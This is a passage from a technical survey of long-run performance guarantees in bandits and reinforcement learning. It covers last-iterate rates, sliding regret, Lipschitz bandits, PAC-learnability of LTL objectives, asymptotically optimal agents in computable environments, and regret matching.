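**Elimination.** Liu and colleagues prove that successive elimination, which pulls the remaining arms in turn until their confidence intervals separate, attains the rate t^(−1/2). Suppose all intervals contain the true means, which has probability at least 1 − δ. Then the player never drops the best arm. If an arm with gap Δ is still in use at stage t, the player has pulled each remaining arm at least about t/K times, where K is the number of arms at the start. The intervals are therefore short, and the arm could only have survived if

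Δ ≤ √(14K ln(4Kt²/δ) / t).

For two arms and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side falls below 0.1 at about stage 77,000. With probability at least 95%, the player uses only the 0.6 arm from then on.

**Optimism.** UCB1 has no uniform last-iterate guarantee because it keeps returning to the worse arm forever, and each return loses the full gap. With lil'UCB the returns stop, but very late. As the player keeps pulling the better arm, that arm's bonus slowly shrinks, and sometimes the worse arm's index becomes the higher one again. With the constant payoffs above, the player pulls the worse arm 666 times, about 630 of them in the first million stages and the last at about stage 1.6 billion.

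Liu and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently small gap Δ there is a stage t at which lil'UCB's shortfall is at least of order t^(−1/4). Their proof uses a rough bound on how much the worse arm's bonus falls at its last pull. The fall is actually proportional to Δ³, so the last pull comes at a stage of order Δ^(−6) and the shortfall there is of order t^(−1/6), apart from iterated logarithms. Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB has any uniform last-iterate guarantee.

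A policy can make mistakes later and still lose less. With the same constant payoffs and δ = 0.05, successive elimination pulls the worse arm about 4,370 times, all within the first 8,740 stages, and loses 437. lil'UCB pulls it 666 times and loses only 67. UCB1's loss has no upper limit, but it does not exceed 437 until about stage three billion. Liu and colleagues expect optimistic algorithms in general to lose less at first and more after some turning point, and suggest locating that point before using an algorithm in practice.

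The results also cover episodic reinforcement learning, with a guarantee of order t^(−1/2). However, the algorithm has to go through all A^(SH) deterministic plans, so it is not practical for large problems.

A simpler policy pulls the arm that looks best but explores at random with a probability that falls over time. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that this policy cannot achieve a rate of t^(−1/2) even for bandits. If the probability of exploring is t^(−a), the player has explored about t^(1−a) times by stage t, so the estimates are accurate to about t^(−(1−a)/2). Exploration adds an expected loss of about t^(−a). The estimation error and this loss are equal at a = 1/3, which gives a rate of only t^(−1/3). The paper's algorithm instead explores only among actions that are still plausibly good, much as elimination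 does.

In repeated zero-sum games, how fast players can converge to equilibrium depends on what they observe. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites recent work showing that players who see only their own payoffs cannot in general converge faster than t^(−1/4), and that an algorithm attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. Players who also see their opponents' actions can converge faster.

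One can also bound the *average* shortfall at each stage. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) studies Tsallis-INF, a randomised algorithm related to Exp3 that attains the best order of regret both for fixed payoff distributions and for payoffs chosen by an adversary. For fixed distributions, the paper proves that the algorithm's expected shortfall at stage t is of order 1/t, and that this exponent is the best possible for the algorithm when there is a single best arm. Logarithmic regret alone would not imply this, since the mistakes could be concentrated at particular stages. The bound contains the factor Δ^(−8), where Δ is the smallest gap. This factor is 100 million for a gap of 0.1, so the bound gives little information about the early stages.

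The 1/t rate is consistent with the t^(−1/2) limit, which applies to bounds that hold for all gaps at once. The 1/t rate describes the average over runs at each stage separately, so it does not give a uniform last-iterate guarantee.

### Runs of consecutive mistakes

A policy with sublinear expected regret in every problem cannot stop making mistakes, but it can spread them out. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) measures how spread out they are with the *sliding regret*, the largest pseudo-regret that keeps recurring in windows of W stages, however late in the run. This is the limit superior of R(t + W) − R(t) as t tends to infinity, where R(t) is the cumulative pseudo-regret up to stage t.

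Boone's results are for two arms with payoffs of 0 and 1. If a policy has sublinear expected regret in every problem, its sliding regret lies between Δ and WΔ, where Δ is the gap and W is the number of stages in a window. The lower bound holds because the player must pull the worse arm infinitely often, and the upper bound holds because the player can pull it at most W times in a window. Thompson sampling attains the lower bound and UCB attains the upper bound, although both have logarithmic expected regret.

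For Thompson sampling, the probability of pulling the worse arm at a late stage t is roughly 1/t, whatever happened in the last few stages. The probability of two such pulls within a window of W stages starting at t is then roughly W²/t². These probabilities have a finite sum over t, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many windows contain two mistakes. The same argument applies to MED, a policy that chooses each arm with a probability that falls exponentially with the evidence against it.

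UCB behaves differently because a win on the worse arm makes another pull of it more likely. Late in the run, the two indices are almost equal. If the worse arm wins after n pulls, its average rises by about 0.5/n, while its bonus falls by only about 0.05/n. So its index rises, and the player pulls it again. Each win has probability 0.5, so whenever the player switches to the worse arm, the chance of at least W pulls in a row is at least about 0.5^W. The player switches infinitely often, so for every W, runs of W mistakes almost surely keep occurring.

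Boone also considers the expected loss starting from such a switch. The player stays with the worse arm roughly as long as it has won more than 55% of its pulls since the switch. With a long window, the player stays for about seven pulls on average, so the expected loss is at least about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for Thompson sampling. Boone's simulations with means 0.9 and 0.8 suggest that the lower bound for those means is close to the actual loss.

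The same result holds for most other policies that pull the arm with the highest index, including KL-UCB, which attains Lai and Robbins's constant. So two policies can have the same leading term in expected regret but opposite extremes of sliding regret. In a drug trial, this difference would affect fairness, because several patients in a row might get the drug that has done worse so far, and a patient who knew this could wait until the run was over.

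A policy can have small sliding regret without randomising. The square-number player almost surely makes mistakes only at scheduled trials from some point on. The gaps between these trials keep growing, so this player's sliding regret is also Δ, although its expected regret is at least of order √T. Sliding regret is defined in the limit and gives no bound on how long the limiting behaviour takes to begin. Boone also notes that very long runs of mistakes under UCB may be extremely rare.

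### The criteria compared

The table is for two arms with a fixed gap Δ and payoffs of 0 and 1. The last two columns also use a fixed δ. UBEV has the same kind of confidence width as lil'UCB, so the last column covers both.

| Criterion | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Successive elimination | Uniform-PAC methods (lil'UCB, UBEV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | order ln T | order ln T | linear in some problems | linear in some problems |
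| Regret in a single run | order ln T, almost surely | order ln T, almost surely | bounded, with probability at least 1 − δ | bounded, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| PAC bound for every ε, counting actual pulls | no | no | yes | yes |
| PAC bound for every ε, counting the player's probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform-PAC bound, counting actual pulls | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shortfall of order t^(−1/2) at every stage, up to logarithms | no | no | yes | no |
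| Sliding regret over W stages | WΔ | Δ | 0, with probability at least 1 − δ | 0, with probability at least 1 − δ |

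## When is no explicit rate possible, and when does even success in the limit fail?

The rates so far hold for problems with finitely many arms, states or games, and they get worse or disappear in larger classes. With infinitely many arms, the best rate is either barely above ln T or at least about √T, and in some cases no policy has sublinear regret. When the objective concerns an infinite run, such as reaching a goal again and again, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment, though a player can still succeed in the limit. When the environment can be any computable one, a deterministic player cannot even guarantee that its shortfall tends to zero.

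### Infinitely many arms

A seller who can charge any price between 0 and 1 has infinitely many arms. Without further assumptions, the seller can't use what they learn about one price to judge the others. In *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2008) study *Lipschitz bandits*, in which similar arms have similar payoffs. The player knows a distance between any two arms, and their mean payoffs differ by at most that distance. Each arm's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and follow a fixed distribution.

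For any given set of arms and distances, they prove that exactly one of two things is true.

- For every function f that grows faster than ln T, some policy has expected regret of order f(T) or less in every problem.
- For every function g that grows more slowly than √T, every policy has a problem in which its expected regret is not of order g(T) or less.

No set of arms has a best rate in between, such as T^(1/4). Which case applies depends on the *completion* of the set, which is the set together with the missing limits of sequences of arms. For example, the completion of the fractions between 0 and 1 is the whole interval. The lower rate is possible exactly when the completion is *countable*, meaning that one can list its arms in a sequence, and *compact*. Compactness here means that, for every r > 0, there are finitely many arms such that every arm is within distance r of one of them.

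| Arms | Completion | Lowest possible growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | compact and countable | ln T |
| 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | compact and countable | anything faster than ln T |
| All fractions between 0 and 1 | compact but uncountable | T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors |
| Infinitely many, all at distance 1 from one another | not compact | no sublinear rate |

For the interval, a simple policy attains the rate T^(2/3). The player uses only K evenly spaced arms, one of which is within 1/(2K) of the best arm. Over T stages, the player loses at most T/(2K) by ignoring the other arms, and about √(KT) more while learning which of the K arms is best. With K close to T^(1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3).

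**Barely above ln T.** A player can do much better with a countable set of arms. For example, with arms 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the player reserves about f(T) of the first T stages for trials and spreads them over arm 0 and a slowly growing list of the other arms. The number of trials of each listed arm grows faster than ln T, so large errors in the averages soon become extremely rare. At all other stages, the player pulls arm 0 if its average is within a slowly shrinking tolerance of the highest average, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average.

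If arm 0 is a best arm, the player almost always pulls it. If not, the player eventually rejects it. Arms close to 0 have almost the same mean as arm 0, so they aren't best either. That leaves only finitely many arms that can compete with the best one, and the player eventually tells these apart. Either way, mistakes outside the trials add only a finite amount to the expected regret. Kleinberg and Slivkins's general algorithm also relies on a special ordering of the arms, which exists for every compact countable set.

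No policy can guarantee the rate ln T itself on any infinite set of arms. In the example, suppose arm 0 has mean 1/2 and arm 1/n has mean 1/2 − 1/(4n²). These means are close enough that one could raise any single arm's mean to just above 1/2 without violating the distance constraints. By Lai and Robbins's bound, a policy with regret of order ln T in every problem must therefore incur regret of at least about 2n² ln T from arm 1/n. The first ten of these arms alone contribute about 770 ln T. Including more arms increases this total without limit, so the regret grows faster than any multiple of ln T.

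To prove a lower bound of √T, Kleinberg and Slivkins need a single problem in which the regret is large at infinitely many times, whereas the square-root bound for two arms used a different problem for each T. An uncountable compact set contains a subset in which every arm has others arbitrarily close to it. The payoff function can therefore have a peak with a smaller peak on it, a still smaller one on that, and so on. At every scale, the player needs many pulls to find which of several places holds the next peak.

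**No sublinear rate.** If all arms are at distance 1 from one another, trying one gives no information about the others. Suppose ordinary arms have mean 0.5 and hidden arms have means 0.625, 0.6875, 0.71875 and so on, each halving the remaining gap to 0.75. Each hidden arm can be placed at random among so many arms that the player is very unlikely to find it before a chosen late stage. If these stages are far enough apart, the regret at infinitely many of them exceeds any given sublinear function by a growing factor. Kleinberg and Slivkins prove that sublinear regret is impossible whenever the completion of the space of arms is not compact, even if the player sees the payoffs of all arms after every stage.

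Seeing all payoffs helps in the compact countable case, where expected regret can stay bounded. For uncountable sets, expected regret still cannot grow more slowly than √T.

In all these results, the constant in "of order f(T)" may depend on the payoff distributions, as it does in the logarithmic bound for UCB1. If one constant had to work for every problem, the regret bound would have to grow at least as fast as √T, as with two arms.

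### Objectives about an infinite run

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is a sum of rewards, but some goals are easier to state as a condition on the whole run, such as "reach the goal eventually", "never enter the pit" or "visit the charging station again and again". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for such conditions, with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The player tries to maximise the probability that the run satisfies the formula.

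Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an LTL objective is PAC-learnable. The environment is a *Markov decision process*, with finitely many states and fixed but unknown probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The player collects N samples and then recommends a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the LTL formula must be within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. This kind of PAC bound limits the number of samples collected before the recommendation, not the number of mistakes.

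An LTL objective is PAC-learnable exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that whether a run satisfies it can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Stay upright for 100 steps" is finitary, but "stay upright forever" is not.

The proof uses two nearly identical environments, each with a start state, a goal and a pit. The player can never leave the goal or the pit.

| Action in the start state | Environment A | Environment B |
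|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | goal with probability p, otherwise stay | pit with probability p, otherwise stay |
| Action 2 | pit with probability p, otherwise stay | goal with probability p, otherwise stay |

If the objective is to reach the goal, always using the right action succeeds with probability 1, and always using the other one succeeds with probability 0. But the player cannot tell A from B until it has left the start state at least once. The probability of not having done so in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, and in that case any recommendation is wrong in at least one environment with probability 1/2 or more. To keep the chance of failure below δ in both, the player needs

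N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if p = 0.1, about 2,300 if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions never change, so no N works for every p. The player cannot avoid the problem by choosing which state and action to sample, because only samples from the start state are informative.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to other formulas by relabeling the states. For example, a run that has visited a charging station a million times can still fail the formula "Visit the charging station again and again" by never visiting it again. If the start state and the goal count as charging stations and the pit does not, a run satisfies this formula exactly when it ends in the goal, and the same bound on N applies. Every formula that is not finitary has a similar loop, which a run can repeat any number of times before the rest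 of the run determines whether the formula holds.

In the paper's experiments with published algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A user who does not know p cannot tell when to stop.

Discounted rewards do not have this problem. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight. The objective of eventually reaching a goal is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can agree for a billion steps and still differ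 in whether they ever reach it.

Discounting makes the objective learnable by changing what counts as a serious mistake. Suppose p is one in a million and the player earns 1 per step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, with the same discounting. On a scale where earning 1 forever has value 1, the right action has a value of about 0.0001. A player who never finds that action loses almost nothing by this measure, even though the player never reaches the goal.

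### What the player would need to know

A player with some information about the probabilities can still have an explicit bound. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the *ε-recurrence time*. Under a fixed policy that chooses actions by the current state alone, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that group. The policy's ε-recurrence time L is the smallest number of steps in which the run visits every state of such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The ε-recurrence time of the whole environment is the largest L over all policies of this kind.

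After L steps, the recurring part of the run very probably shows what will happen forever. In environments A and B with ε = 0.05, L is about 3,000 if p = 0.001 and about 3 million if p = 0.000001. A known upper bound on L therefore rules out the very small values of p that caused the problem.

Their algorithm resembles R-max.

1. The player treats an action in a state as known once it has sampled it k times.
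2. It builds a model from the observed frequencies, assuming that every unknown action satisfies the objective for certain.
3. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it for L steps, returns to the initial state and updates the model.
4. It stops when the policy can reach only known actions within L steps.

With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. While learning, the player has a policy that falls short by more than 9ε for a number of steps of order

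S³AL³/ε⁴

at most, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The bound is explicit but very conservative. For a small grid with 12 states and 4 actions, L = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm with this k in about 40 minutes and never saw it return a non-optimal policy, which suggests that far fewer samples would be enough.

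If the player knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability, it can calculate an upper bound on L, but this bound can be far too high. With three states and a smallest probability of 0.001, the bound is about 22 billion steps for ε = 0.05, while environments A and B require 3,000.

Knowing a lower limit on the non-zero probabilities also makes a regret bound possible. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) gives an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The player first learns which transitions are possible, then treats the problem as reaching certain states while avoiding others.

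### Learning such objectives in the limit

Without any such knowledge, success in the limit is still possible. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for LTL and for a larger class of conditions that a finite automaton can check, which settles an open problem. The proof first translates the condition into rewards, so that any policy that maximizes the long-run average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the condition.

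The rewards must depend on past moves. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and then drive elsewhere forever. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same long-run average reward, because a single visit does not affect the average. The paper therefore uses a *reward machine*, which here records whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

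The player then solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. Each is PAC-learnable, so the player can solve the kth one to any chosen accuracy with a failure probability of at most 2^(−k). By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many attempts fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the accuracy is high enough, every successful attempt gives a policy that is optimal for the original condition.

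The required closeness depends on the unknown probabilities. In environments A and B, the discounted value of the right action is substantial only if the horizon is long compared with 1/p. The player therefore almost surely ends up with optimal policies but never knows whether it has done so yet.

### All computable environments

The environments so far have had fixed states or fixed payoff distributions. A far more general class contains every environment whose responses a computer program can calculate, even if those responses depend on everything that has happened. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study the deterministic environments in this class. At each stage the player acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

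Rewards have discount weights w(1), w(2), … with a finite sum. The *value* of a policy at stage t is the weighted average of the rewards it will get from stage t on, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The shortfall at stage t is the highest value any policy could have from that point on, minus the value of the player's own policy. A policy is

- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class, and
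- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the running average of its shortfall does.

When chance is involved, these limits must hold almost surely.

No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak condition. The environment can run the policy's program to predict each action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the shortfall is 1 at every stage.

Allowing policies that no program can compute removes this obstacle, but a deterministic policy still cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this using two actions, *up* and *down*. Suppose some deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting with factor 0.99, where each weight is 99% of the one before.

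1. In the plain environment, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. Always playing up is best and has value 0.5. At the start of a run of 29 downs, the player's value is at most 0.5 × 0.99^29 ≈ 0.374. Since its shortfall tends to zero, it can start such a run only finitely often. Let m be a stage after which it never does.
2. The hidden-reward environment is the same up to stage m. After that, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward. The 29th down pays 1, and so does every later down.
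3. The player never unlocks the reward, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and acts identically. Its value in the hidden-reward environment never exceeds 0.5.
4. A player who plays only down from any later stage on has a value of at least 0.99^28 ≈ 0.755. The policy's shortfall is therefore more than 1/4 at every stage after m, which contradicts the assumption.

For other discount weights, 29 becomes the number of stages that together carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. The weights must be computable, because otherwise the hidden-reward environment might not be.

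The player has to keep testing for hidden rewards, but every test causes a shortfall of at least 0.126 in the plain environment. The player can still be weakly asymptotically optimal by testing less and less often.

### The effect of the discount weights

Rare tests are enough only if each test is short. Lattimore and Hutter also consider the weights w(k) = 1/(k(k + 1)), for which the remaining weight at stage t is 1/t. Half of this weight lies beyond stage 2t, so the player becomes more far-sighted over time, and a reward that takes t stages to unlock is still worth having.

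Suppose up pays 1/2, down pays 1/4, and a player tests for a hidden reward by playing down from stage t to stage 2t. During the first half of the test, the player's value is at least 1/16 below the optimum. That half makes up about a quarter of all stages up to 2t, so the average shortfall at stage 2t is at least about 1/64. A weakly asymptotically optimal player's average shortfall must tend to zero, so it can make only finitely many such tests.

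Now suppose that playing down at every stage from some t to 2t, starting after the player's last test, unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The player never finds this reward, and the value of its policy stays at or below 1/2. Always playing down has a value of at least 5/8, because half the weight lies on stages that give a reward of at least 1/4 and the other half on stages that give 1. The shortfall always stays at least 1/8, so no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights. Leike cites a later theorem by Lattimore that extends this result to all discounting where the effective horizon, the number of stages that carry most of the remaining weight, does not grow more slowly than t.

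For geometric discounting, where the effective horizon is constant, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal policy. The player's model is the first environment in a list of all computable deterministic environments that fits everything observed so far. The player usually acts optimally for this model, but at stage t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about ln t stages in which it chooses every action by tossing a coin.

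- The model eventually stops changing. The player only moves down the list, and it can never pass the true environment, which always fits.
- The final model is good enough. If acting optimally for it led to a lasting average shortfall, there would be very many stages at which the truly optimal actions would disprove the model within some fixed number of steps h. Infinitely many bursts would start at such stages. Each long enough burst would happen to consist of those actions with probability at least 2^(−h−1), so almost surely one of them would disprove the model.
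- Exploration takes up a share of the time that tends to zero, because bursts become rarer much faster than they become longer.

The result gives little information about waiting times, as the second step shows. With discount factor 0.99 and an average shortfall of 0.1, the proof uses h = 368. Bursts reach this length only at about stage e^368, a number with 160 digits, and each then has a chance of about 2^(−369) of consisting of the right actions. The policy is also not computable, since no program can always find the first environment that fits.

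### How randomising makes the strong version possible

A deterministic player commits to a test by starting it, so the player's value drops at that moment. A randomising player can instead take one more step of the test with a small probability at every stage. Monderer and Tennenholtz's player had to randomise so that Nature could not predict its actions, but here there is a reason to randomise even when the environment is not hostile.

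Suppose a player plays down at stage t with probability t^(−1/29), independently of everything else, until it sees a reward of 1. Its shortfall in the plain environment is at most half this probability, which tends to zero. This holds even after 28 downs in a row, because the next action is still almost certainly up. The chance that 29 downs in a row start at stage t is about 1/t. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, such a run almost surely occurs after any given stage, so the player finds any hidden reward of this kind and then stays with down. The shortfall tends to zero in both environments, but slowly. In the plain environment it is still about 0.3 after a million stages and falls to 0.05 only around stage 10^29.

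*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) extends this idea to all computable environments, including those that respond at random. Its agent, Inq (for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), starts by giving each of these environments a positive probability, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It usually takes the action with the highest expected value under these probabilities. It also considers *expeditions*, which are plans for the next m steps chosen to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible.

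The *information gain* measures this reduction. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the expedition. At each stage, Inq takes the next step of a given m-step expedition with probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. It makes a new random decision at every step, so it needs m such decisions to complete the expedition.

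The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal goes as follows.

1. The initial beliefs have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If Inq kept exploring with a probability that did not tend to zero, it would complete infinitely many informative expeditions and gain too much. The probability of exploring therefore almost surely tends to zero.
2. This can happen only if even the most informative expeditions have almost nothing left to teach. For every fixed m, Inq's predictions about the next m steps then become accurate for every possible plan, including plans it does not follow. This step also requires that its probability for the true environment stays above some positive level, which follows from a martingale argument that gives no rate.
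3. The theorem assumes a *bounded horizon*. For every ε there is an m such that, at every stage, the next m steps carry all but a share ε of the remaining weight. Accurate predictions for m steps are then enough to choose a nearly optimal plan, and Inq follows that plan with probability close to 1.

The horizon is bounded under geometric discounting but unbounded under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)). Cohen and colleagues leave the unbounded case open and suspect that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible there. Inq is not computable, and they note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. An approximate version of Inq is practical when the set of possible environments is small. On 20 × 20 grids, it found rewards about as well as another exploring agent, BayesExp, and better than Thompson sampling.

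The proof bounds the total amount of exploration but not when it happens, just as the first Borel–Cantelli argument doesn't bound when the events occur if only the sum of their probabilities is known. The bound is inversely proportional to the initial probability of the true environment, and the player does not know that probability.

### Between strong and weak

Leike adds two conditions, one requiring the shortfall to tend to zero *in mean* and the other *in probability*. These two are equivalent because the shortfall is bounded. The strong condition implies all the others, but neither the in-mean condition nor the weak condition implies the other, as the examples of the square-number player and the player with the doubling blocks showed.

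| Condition | Deterministic policies | Positive result for computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | impossible for computable discount weights | Inq, if the horizon is bounded |
| In mean or in probability | impossible for computable discount weights | Thompson sampling, for any discount weights |
| Weak | impossible if the horizon grows in proportion to t | BayesExp, if the horizon grows more slowly than t |

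A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one possible run, so convergence in mean is the same as ordinary convergence, which the up/down argument rules out.

In this setting, Thompson sampling draws an environment according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a full effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows each draw for a full horizon. In Leike's counterexample, the agent makes a first exploratory move infinitely often and is then certain to make a second. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045 every time, even though such moments become improbable. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically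 optimal, but Leike proves only the in-mean version in his thesis and leaves the weak one open.

An agent that explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward can fail all four conditions. Leike recounts Laurent Orseau's proof that an agent maximising expected reward under fixed initial beliefs eventually stops exploring in some environments. If the environment then changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent's shortfall can stay at 1/2 forever.

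### Traps

All these conditions compare the player with the best policy from the current situation onward. Suppose the player enters a state it cannot leave, where every reward is 0. Every policy then has value 0, so the player has no shortfall and counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem but consider it unavoidable when learning in environments with such states, and they note that PAC bounds for general Markov decision processes have the same defect.

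Leike argues that asymptotic optimality pushes agents into traps, because a dangerous-looking option might lead to a large reward, and an agent that never tries it could fall short of optimal forever. He credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

Total regret would include the loss, but no policy has a good guarantee on total regret. Suppose the player's first choice between two actions fixes its reward forever, at 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and the player does not know which is which. Either choice gives a regret of T after T stages in one of the two possible environments. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both.

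Cohen and colleagues reply that one can still demand that an agent make the best of whatever situation it ends up in. They accept that an agent can meet this condition without being useful, for example by destroying itself at the first stage. Their reply defends asymptotic optimality as a test of learning, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to let the agent explore.

Another response is to assume there are no traps. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if past mistakes matter less and less. In such an environment, if one player has acted optimally from the start and another followed some other policy up to stage t but acts optimally from then on, the difference between their expected values at stage t tends to zero, even for the worst such policy. Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, provided the discount weights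 are positive and never increase and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions, though with no explicit rate.

Recoverability is hard to satisfy with a bounded horizon. If undoing a mistake takes ten stages without reward, a player with discount factor 0.99 loses almost 10% of its value, however late the mistake happens. With a growing horizon, the loss from the same ten stages shrinks over time. Leike suggests weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows without limit but more slowly than t. These weights satisfy the conditions of his regret theorem, but Cohen and colleagues' proof for Inq does not cover them.

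## Why do different long-run criteria pick different policies?

A policy can be optimal under one long-run criterion and fail badly under another, even when the player knows every payoff and probability. This happens because each criterion gives little or no weight to some part of the outcome. A count of good stages does not depend on the size of each stage's payoff, and a long-run average does not depend on any finite number of stages. Discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, and a limit with probability one does not depend on rare runs.

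### Counting and averaging

Consider a problem with two actions and two states, where the player learns the state after each stage.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 3 | 1 |

The safety level, the highest payoff that a single action guarantees in every state, is 1. No payoff is below 1, so every policy meets this standard at every stage. The competitive ratio is 3, and every stage meets that standard too. A player who only counts the stages that meet these standards therefore does as well by using action 1 forever as with any other policy.

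A player who cares about average payoff needs to randomize if Nature can predict the player's actions, because Nature can then hold any deterministic policy to 1 per stage. A player who tosses a fair coin at every stage expects 2 in either state, and the average almost surely tends to 2. No policy can guarantee more, because Nature could toss a coin as well. But the coin-tossing player receives 1 at about half the stages. If a good stage had to pay at least 2, no policy could guarantee good stages more than about half the time.

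The averaging player also passes both counting tests here, but not in the earlier problem, where action 1 pays 1 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and action 2 pays 30 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If a player always uses action 2 in that problem, every stage is good by both standards, but the player earns just 2 per stage if Nature stays in state 2. The mixture that guarantees an average of about 8.05 uses action 1 about 76% of the time. If Nature stays in state 1, each of those stages pays 1 and is bad by both standards.

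Monderer and Tennenholtz contrast their approach with work, going back to Hannan and Blackwell in the 1950s, that optimises the average payoff over time. They note that long-run expected payoffs may not make much sense if the player can only rank outcomes. In the last example, changing the 30 to 300 leaves the ranking of the payoffs unchanged, and always using action 2 still gives only good stages. But the mixture that secures the highest average now uses action 1 about 97% of the time.

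Monderer and Tennenholtz describe the earlier work as aiming for an average payoff close to the probabilistic safety level, which is 2 in the first table. Hannan's more demanding criterion requires the player's long-run average payoff to be at least as high as that of the best single action in hindsight, which is also the comparison in Exp3's regret bound. If state 1 occurs in a fraction f of the stages in the first table, the better single action earns 2 + |1 − 2f| on average. With f = 0.9 this is 2.8, so the coin-tossing player, who still earns 2, fails Hannan's criterion.

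Blackwell's approach to such problems uses games with vector payoffs. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, Katz asks whether a player can force the average payoff vector to approach a chosen set. For Hannan's criterion, the vector records how much more each action would have earned than the player did. The player wants every component's average to end up at or below zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *regret matching* policy achieves this. Let r₁ and r₂ be the total regrets for not having always used action 1 or action 2, with negative totals set to zero. The player uses action 1 with probability r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and action 2 otherwise. If both totals are zero, the player can use either action.

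1. Suppose the next state is one in which action 1 pays 2 more than action 2. On average, the regret for action 1 rises by 2r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and the regret for action 2 falls by 2r₁/(r₁ + r₂).
2. Multiplying these changes by r₁ and r₂ gives two terms that cancel. The same happens in the other state.
3. The expected value of r₁² + r₂² therefore grows by at most 4 per stage, the square of the largest possible change.
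4. After T stages this expected value is at most 4T, so the expected regret against the better single action is at most 2√T.

After 10,000 stages, the player is on average at most 0.02 per stage behind the better action, whatever Nature does.

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, consider Hannan's criterion fairly weak because a player can meet it while missing simple patterns. If two states alternate, each occurs in half the stages, and the criterion requires a payoff of only 2 per stage. A player who noticed the pattern would earn 3. They therefore sort the stages into categories, for example by the previous state, and require the player to do as well as if it had known the frequencies within each category. This is possible as long as the number of categories grows more slowly than the number of stages. But like ordinary regret, this stronger criterion doesn't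 account for how the player's actions affect later outcomes.

### Losses that stop

The reward streams "10 once, then 1 forever" and "0 once, then 1 forever" both have a long-run average of 1, so a player who maximises the average has no reason to take the 10.

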